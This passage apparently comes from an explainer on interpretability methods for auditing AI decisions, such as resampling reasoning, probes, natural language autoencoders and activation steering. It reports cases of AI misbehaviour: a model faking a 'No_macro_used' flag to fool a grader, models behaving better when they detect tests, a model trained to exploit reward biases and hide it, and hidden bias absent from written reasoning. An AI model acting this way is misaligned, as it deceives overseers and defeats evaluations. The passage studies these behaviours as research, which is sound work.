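Macar and colleagues list overqualification among the considerations that most strongly encouraged rejection. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the interview rate by 2.7 points for one résumé. But in their full results, "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four of the eight résumés. This is probably because the score compares a sentence with whatever else the model might have written at that point. By the time the model writes that a candidate may be overqualified, it has usually noted how senior he is, which may already have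 lowered his chances. "Maybe he's overqualified" could then be one of the milder ways to continue. An auditor who deleted only the word "overqualified" from the reasoning about the accountant might conclude that his experience had not mattered, when it had already lowered his chances three sentences earlier.

### Thoughts that the model always has

Du and colleagues object that the divergence measures how much the outcomes change, but not in which direction. They prefer a measure they call the *advantage* of a step, the probability of the original decision after the step minus its probability just before. In the earlier example, the model rejects the accountant in 70% of runs with the sentence about her 25 years. Across 100 runs that continue from just before the sentence, including those in which the model writes something similar, it rejects her in 58. The advantage is 12 percentage points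 toward rejection.

A step can be essential and still have an advantage of zero. If the model mentions the accountant's 25 years in every run, deleting the remark changes nothing, because the model will write it again. Du and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, since such a step adds nothing to what was already likely. That makes sense for finding the turning points in a solution, but it is a serious gap in the accountant's case, because a consideration that comes up every time may be the main reason for her rejection. The original importance measure is meant to address this by counting only runs with a different thought, but Du and colleagues point out that when a model nearly always writes the same thing, too few such runs remain for a stable estimate.

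Partly for this reason, researchers have mostly chosen cases that could go either way. If a model rejects an applicant in 99% of runs, few resampled runs will end differently, so an auditor would learn more by editing the résumé.

The measures also depend on what counts as the same thought. Bogdan and colleagues treat two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median across all sentence pairs in their data. This cutoff is convenient, but it doesn't necessarily separate one idea from another. For example, "She would get bored here" might or might not count as repeating the idea that the accountant is overqualified, and importance++ could change considerably depending on whether it does.

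### Cost and access

Bogdan and colleagues' solutions averaged about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences, with about half of the text left to write on average, takes roughly 30 million tokens for one solution. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found a way to use fewer tokens. They generated 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models and found that answer probabilities stay nearly flat for long stretches, then jump at a few points. Most of the other variation was sampling noise. Pooling results from neighboring positions made 30 runs about as informative as 100, but it didn't help at the largest jumps, where an auditor most wants accurate measurements.

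Reading the reasoning would take even less effort, but it works badly. In one geometry solution that Du and colleagues examined, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first remark made no difference, but the second raised the probability of its final answer from 52% to 94%. Language models that read such solutions were poor at picking out the steps that mattered. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found that a program using a reasoning model's activations could identify the necessary steps at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for a language model that read the text.

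In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained models to predict from a single chain of thought how often the same answer would recur, and how much removing part of the prompt would change it. These models predicted more accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company could use such forecasts to decide which of its thousands of rejections to resample.

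Some researchers avoid generating new text. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) argues that after an edit, a model often takes such a different path that the two versions are hard to compare. Its method keeps the original text and blocks the model from using an earlier passage at certain points. Bogdan and colleagues tried a similar form of blocking, and its results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated their blocking test on two 32-billion-parameter models and found that it identified which steps logically depended on which no better than picking the nearest sentences.

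Outsiders can't yet run most of these tests on the leading commercial models. Resampling requires seeing the full chain of thought and making the model continue from an edited version of it. Napa and colleagues report that closed frontier models don't allow this kind of continuation. The hint and résumé experiments used models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to much larger ones. Developers can resample their own models, and the investigation of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents involving Claude used resampling on real events.

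Even a developer with full access would miss any influence that bypasses the written reasoning. The accountant's résumé stays in the prompt, so the model can draw on it again when it writes the verdict. If her college year makes "reject" more likely at that point, it does so in every continuation, with or without the sentence about her experience, and comparing the two sets of runs would not reveal the effect of her age.

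## Reading a model's activations

If the accountant's college year affects the verdict without affecting the written reasoning, resampling the reasoning won't reveal it. But the year can affect the verdict only through the model's activations, which anyone with the weights can record. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and the model produces one at every layer for every token it processes. Working out what the numbers mean is harder than recording them. Even a perfect translation wouldn't settle whether the accountant's age affected the verdict, because a model could represent that she is probably in her late forties without using that in its decision, just as a fair recruiter could notice her age without holding it against her.

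### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

A *linear probe* looks for one concept. To build one for age, researchers would run the model on résumés from older and younger applicants, record the activations, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe then gives any new activation h a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The probe's numbers w together define the direction. A high score suggests the model is representing an older applicant. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic built a probe for whether Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, recognized that it was in a test, and got a positive result 8% to 17% of the time. A probe's accuracy depends on the examples used to build it. If the older applicants also had more experience, the "age" probe might detect experience instead. A model may also store a concept in several directions,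 and a probe built from one kind of example can miss the others.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature and each f is its strength. Training penalizes the network for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest. They might label one that responds to "retired" and "grandchildren" as "older person". These labels can oversimplify what a feature responds to. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

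An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its training questions have known answers. For example, researchers might tell a model to bring up quantum mechanics, then ask the oracle what the model is about to discuss. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that rewording a question could change an oracle's scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up, building on details in the question. An auditor who asks "Does the model think this applicant is too old?" therefore suggests an answer that the oracle may repeat even if it is false.

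### How a natural language autoencoder works

The same paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA describes an activation in English without needing a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study and works like this:

1. Researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
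2. The first copy, the *activation verbalizer*, gets a fixed request to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the *activation reconstructor*, reads only this description and produces an activation from it.
4. Software compares the rebuilt activation with the original. The closer they are, the higher the description scores.

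Training tries to minimize the reconstruction loss:

L = the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The double bars and the square mean subtracting one list of numbers from the other, squaring each difference and adding them up. Researchers usually report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

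The denominator is the loss from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation, h̄. If that loss is 0.50 and the NLA's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A perfect NLA would score 1, and those in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction, since the right answer is known. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those from which the reconstructor rebuilt the activation most accurately.

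This process fails if both copies start from scratch, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. So an NLA first learns to imitate another model's guesses, which are based on the text rather than the activations.

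*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the training objective doesn't force the descriptions to be faithful. They don't even have to be readable, since the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

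NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the initial training on summaries. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What NLAs found in Claude

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One test was a version of the scenario in which a model can blackmail Kyle. In one run, Claude decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of Claude's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

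To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any token referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that this happened in 16% of runs in a test of destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Checking more tokens would flag more responses, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparison. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Claude openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the passage where Claude mentioned it.

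Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure of suspicion by changing things that should make Claude more or less suspicious. The measure rose when they pushed Claude's activations toward the concept of being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests.

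NLAs also revealed signs of reasoning about graders. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line setting "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, though Claude had written nothing about a grader or misleading one.

The most convincing case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, Claude replied in Russian to someone who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They saw the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They suspected that some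 training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later confirmed this without relying on the NLA by finding such examples.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which the researchers knew the hidden cause of the model's behavior. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which described 52 biases in the programs that score models' answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered the motive behind the odd behavior. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, and auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs trained on a later layer of the model often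 mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them.

### Steering with an edited description

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also use an NLA to change what a model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually completes the couplet with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a direction:

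Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They added this to Claude's real activation at that point, scaled by a strength α:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When the strength was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

In another experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment because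 the edit didn't contain the new answer. But the behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### How often the descriptions are false

NLAs often invent details. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. To estimate how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and compare them with the original text. The results depended heavily on the type of claim:

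| Type of claim | Example | Share not supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 36% |
| Named person or thing | It mentions a Korean figure called Jungjong | 72% |
| Specific detail | It contains a particular quotation | 76% |

False claims were usually at least related to the text. For example, the NLA might name a historical chronicle that didn't appear in a passage about similar records.

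These figures cover only claims about the text, which a reader can check. An auditor can read the accountant's résumé to check an NLA's claim that it mentions Ohio, but has no such way to check a claim that the model finds her too old. Nobody knows how often claims of that second kind are false. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it might infer from her college year that she is in her late forties even if the screening model never did.

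Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They recommend reading descriptions for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighboring tokens, because those are more likely to be true. They also recommend treating the result as a hypothesis and checking it by another method. They point out that the verbalizer sees only one activation, so it should be less able to piece together new conclusions than a model that rereads the whole conversation.

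Later work reduced the false claims somewhat. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used another model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions mostly became vaguer. For example, the original NLA placed a Korean-language event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, when the text only mentioned Cornell gift cards. The new one described it as an academic event in a "likely university setting". Applying the rewards only briefly, at the end of training, made the checkable claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

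### Training an NLA on false summaries

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries it starts from. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence but stopped within 100 rounds of the main training. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

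The researchers then asked Claude for false but related summaries of each text. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. An NLA that started from these false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from normal summaries. Yet 99.3% of the statements from the NLA that started from false summaries were implausible, meaning they did not fit the text.

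One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Other work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, contributes far more to the reconstruction than the rest. The researchers trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements may also help if they vary with the text in a regular way. If the verbalizer always described textile workshops as Portuguese fishing crafts, the reconstructor could learn that "Portuguese fishing crafts" meant textile workshops.

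The experiment shows that a good reconstruction score is a very poor indicator of whether a description is true. The result is weaker evidence about the NLAs that Anthropic uses. Even the normal NLA tested was poor, with only 7.6% of its statements plausible, down from 21% before the main training. The Opus 4.6 NLA was right far more often, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. Its accuracy may be largely due to the summaries it started from.

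### Picking out a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more basic than invented details, because training rewards a description for picking out a state, whether or not the description is right about what the state does. They imagine a description with two parts. One lists the apologetic words that trigger a state, such as "sorry", and the other interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

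In the accountant's case, one description might read "25 years of experience, too senior for the role", and another "25 years of experience, too old for the role". They give very different reasons for rejecting her, but their wording is nearly the same and they might produce nearly the same activation.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of one published NLA to compare pairs of descriptions. The winner in each pair was the description from which the reconstructor produced an activation closer to the real one. The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against a copy of itself with one claim changed. The second result comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is hardly distinguishable from chance.

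The second result may look worse than it should, because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true. NLAs get many details wrong, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no right answer. All the claims were also about the conversation, so the test doesn't show how well an NLA would distinguish "too senior" from "too old" as the model's reason.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated reconstruction as proof, and Šekrst and Geld credit them for backing up each case study with another method. For instance, when Claude ignored a rigged calculator and reported its own answer, attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, supported the NLA's account. But Šekrst and Geld argue that such checks are hardest to find where NLAs would be most useful. If a model is hiding a motive, nobody has the true answer to compare with the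 description. They also think the checks on test awareness prove less than they seem to. Something in Claude does distinguish tests from real use, but it could be responding to how artificial the prompt looks, without any belief about being tested.

Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about the reward experiment. Editing "reward" to "penalty" may have worked like adding a new instruction, in which case it doesn't show that Claude originally held a belief about rewards. That is a fair objection to the word "belief", but for an auditor the more important finding is that changing this part of Claude's activations changed its answer. Šekrst and Geld recommend this kind of test. They suggest editing the part of a description that covers what a state does, and marking that part as unverified if the rebuilt activation stays the same. If the activation changes, researchers can steer the model with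 the difference and check whether it behaves as the description implies.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

If NLAs and similar tools reveal why a model did something, they should help people predict what it would do if the cause were removed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with a system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. Instead of planting hints, it looks for odd behavior in response to ordinary prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots:

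1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags anything unexpected that happens at least 30% of the time.
3. Opus investigates by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers keep only the well-supported ones.

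In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but it gives numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently misled it. In another case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Each investigation cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

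Karvonen and colleagues then turned the experiments into a quiz. For each question, they described a behavior and an edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. They also removed edits that changed several things at once and effects that didn't reappear in a second test. This left 1,294 questions about Gemma.

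Claude Opus 4.8 gave a probability for each quiz question. In one condition it saw only the original conversation. In the others it could also use one of three tools up to five times to read Gemma's activations. The researchers did not let it edit the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. They repeated the quiz with two other companies' models. Each score below is the chance that a predictor assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

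| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

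### Why the tools didn't help

The predictors used the tools' output, which sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma was representing the difference between programs that can write and those that can't, so the predictor lowered its probability of a change from 50% to 25%, which was the right direction.

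In other cases the tools misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had identified the default setting as the source of the name.

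The main problem was that the descriptions rarely connected a cause with its effect. They usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but a reader could already see those in the conversation. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behavior, the descriptions the predictor chose to read stated the cause in only three cases (0.6%). Describing every token raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that changed behavior and 30% of those that didn't, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation improved the score by only 0.001.

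With so little information about causes, the predictor tended to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. The NLA lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that worked, and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether NLAs are especially good for suggesting hypotheses. They described four behaviors from the NLA paper, including the language switching, to two older Claude models that could not have learned about the paper in training. At least 60% of the time, the models' first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had pointed to. This suggests that the researchers might have thought of the faulty training data without an NLA. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. An NLA could also still help researchers choose between several good guesses.

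### How far the result reaches

In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviors in the quiz were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd turns in stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make the representation easier to read. Auditors also tend to follow up on unusually specific or surprising descriptions, which may be more informative than the average description in the quiz. They often want to know what a model recognized, for example that it was hiding something, and this recognition can matter even if it didn't cause the behavior.

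The quiz also differs from the auditing game that NLAs did well in. Training a model to hide a motive tends to leave unusual content in its activations, such as references to an Oxford study in the middle of a recipe. An auditor can spot this content because nothing in the conversation explains it. When the cause is an ordinary phrase in the prompt, the auditor has no such oddity to notice.

Still, claims about what a model recognized often suggest what caused its behavior. For example, an audit's finding that Claude regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate is reassuring only if Claude would have left the check alone had it thought bypassing it was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive for now. They also recommend that reports separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the conversation.

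It isn't clear whether better tools would solve the problem. The activations may contain the causal information in a form that current tools miss, or researchers may need to study the weights too. Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence that the activations contain little of this information. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, then one more question with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used an NLA's description to decide whether the square was responsible. Several improvements to the NLA, including letting it read many layers at once, helped with most other tasks but not with this one.

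NLAs did much better at revealing what Qwen had inferred from a text. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed the age group of a blog's author more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the blog itself. An NLA might therefore reveal that a screening model had estimated the accountant's age, even if the model didn't mention it when asked. That would give an auditor a good reason to delete her college year and run the model again.

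## Changing a model's activations

If a probe or an NLA reveals that the screening model put the accountant in her late forties, an auditor still has to find out whether her age counted against her. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe can detect a concept very accurately even when pushing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change the model's behavior. Something earlier in the network may be affecting both the activation and the decision, just as falling air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings rain.

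Researchers test what an activation does by changing it partway through a run, letting the rest of the network continue from the altered numbers, and checking whether the answer changes.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Researchers mostly make these changes in three ways. Applied to the accountant, they would look like this:

| Method | Input | Change | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Her résumé, and a copy with a later college year | Replace an activation in the first run with the matching one from the second | How much the score for "reject" falls compared with "interview" |
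| Ablation | Her résumé | Remove the part of each activation that lies along an "age" direction | The rejection rate before and after |
| Steering | Her résumé | Add or subtract a multiple of the "age" direction | How the rejection rate moves as the multiple grows |

In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use patching on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". They run the model on a second version of the sentence, copy activations from that run into the first, and measure how far the model's scores shift toward the second version's answer. The main attraction of patching is that the copied activations are ones the model really produces.

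Ablation can leave the network in a state it would never normally reach. When Karvonen and Marks set the directions for race and gender to zero in Google's Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers. If a screening model stops rejecting older applicants after ablation because its output has become incoherent, an auditor can't conclude anything about how age affected its decisions.

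Anthropic used steering when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behavior in these tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for being tested by comparing the activations from a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This suggests that recognizing the tests had kept the rate down. But steering can have side effects, and DeepMind's team considers ruling them out a core difficulty.

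### From Austin to Sacramento

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to find out how it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the whole association.

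The researchers began with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features inside the model influence one another and the answer. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, another from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They then tested these paths in Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

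The researchers also ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas.

The swap shows that Claude's answer depended on its representation of Texas, since changing the state changed the capital to match. A probe could have shown only that Claude represented Texas. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin evidently wasn't strong enough to preserve the original answer. Swapping in places that weren't US states required a stronger intervention.

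### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. The graph had two main parallel paths. One estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a number near 92. The other found the exact last digit, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

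When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, as schools teach. If Claude had used this method, the tens digit would have depended on the sum of the last digits. But suppressing the last-digit path left the approximate path mostly intact, and suppressing the approximate path didn't affect the last-digit path. The researchers also traced the conversation in which they asked for the explanation and found the same features active, so Claude hadn't switched methods.

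This tests a self-report more directly than planting a hint does. In a hint experiment, someone can argue that the explanation is merely incomplete, but this explanation lists steps that the researchers could look for in the model. They also didn't have to compare groups, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their shoppers. Reading the explanation more carefully wouldn't have shown whether the model followed those steps, because all the arithmetic is right.

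The explanation is partly true. Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, but it seems to have made up the carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because a model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, but learns to add through a separate process. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain their choices.

Claude may have answered as it did because "how did you get that?" sounds like a request for a method that a person could follow, but that doesn't make the answer faithful. A better objection is that the graph might have missed a carrying step. Researchers could test this by replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "1 plus 2". The model should then answer 83 if it carries, because it would no longer have a 1 to carry, or 93 if it combines a total near 92 with a last digit of 3.

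The same test would be very hard to run on a person. Suppose a woman adds 36 and 59 and says she carried the one. A psychologist could time her on many sums to see whether sums with carrying take her longer, but that would at best show how she usually adds. To match the experiment on Claude, researchers would have to record the brain cells involved in this particular sum, know which cells represented the last digits and which represented the rough total, and suppress one group while watching the other.

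The same method can also support a model's explanation. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and had it suggest one further symptom to ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the word appeared. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem better. Claude's explanation had therefore correctly named a cause of its original suggestion.

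### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks applied ablation to hiring. They instructed every model not to discriminate. These instructions worked with simple prompts, and interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and culture description, the gap for one of these models, Mistral Small 24B, grew to 11 points.

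Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favored Black and female candidates by 6 to 9 points when they evaluated candidates for a job at Meta and could answer only yes or no. Having them reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference, which suggests that those phrases weren't the main cause.

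Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of its reasoning about these résumés acknowledged race or gender.

To remove the bias from the open models, they edited the activations in four steps:

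1. Run the model on invented scenarios that differ in the race or gender of the person described, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b.
4. While the model screens a real résumé, move every activation to the midpoint.

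For an activation v, the last step is

new v = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Suppose the average is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, so the midpoint is 3. An activation at 4.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.2 moves up by 0.8, so both end at 3. The rest of the activation stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every token and every layer.

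The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit did little damage otherwise. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and in settings without bias the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. So the edit doesn't seem to have reduced the bias merely by making the models worse at the job.

Changing activations can help explain why an edit to a résumé changes a model's decision. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead gave each candidate an affiliation with a college. Models favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college also suggests prestige and a region, so the preference alone doesn't prove that race was responsible. But changing activations along the race direction, which came from scenarios unrelated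 to colleges, removed most of this bias too. This is fairly strong evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it.

Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasoning of commercial models but edited the activations of open ones, so the study doesn't quite show a hidden cause and its removal in the same model. Its results also concern gaps between groups, so to learn about the accountant, an auditor would have to run the accountant's résumé many times with and without the edit. The auditor would also need a direction for age, which Karvonen and Marks didn't study. Like a probe, that direction could mix age with experience, and then a lower rejection rate wouldn't show which of the two had affected the decision.

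### What attribution graphs leave out

Karvonen and Marks already knew which concepts they wanted to remove, but attribution graphs could reveal steps that nobody had thought to look for. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work on these graphs.

However, the graphs describe Claude only indirectly. Lindsey and colleagues thought Claude's neurons each did too many unrelated things to interpret, so they trained a substitute with 30 million features that roughly reproduces what the neurons do. Wherever the substitute differs from Claude, the graph includes an "error node" representing the difference, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also left out many minor influences and grouped similar features by hand.

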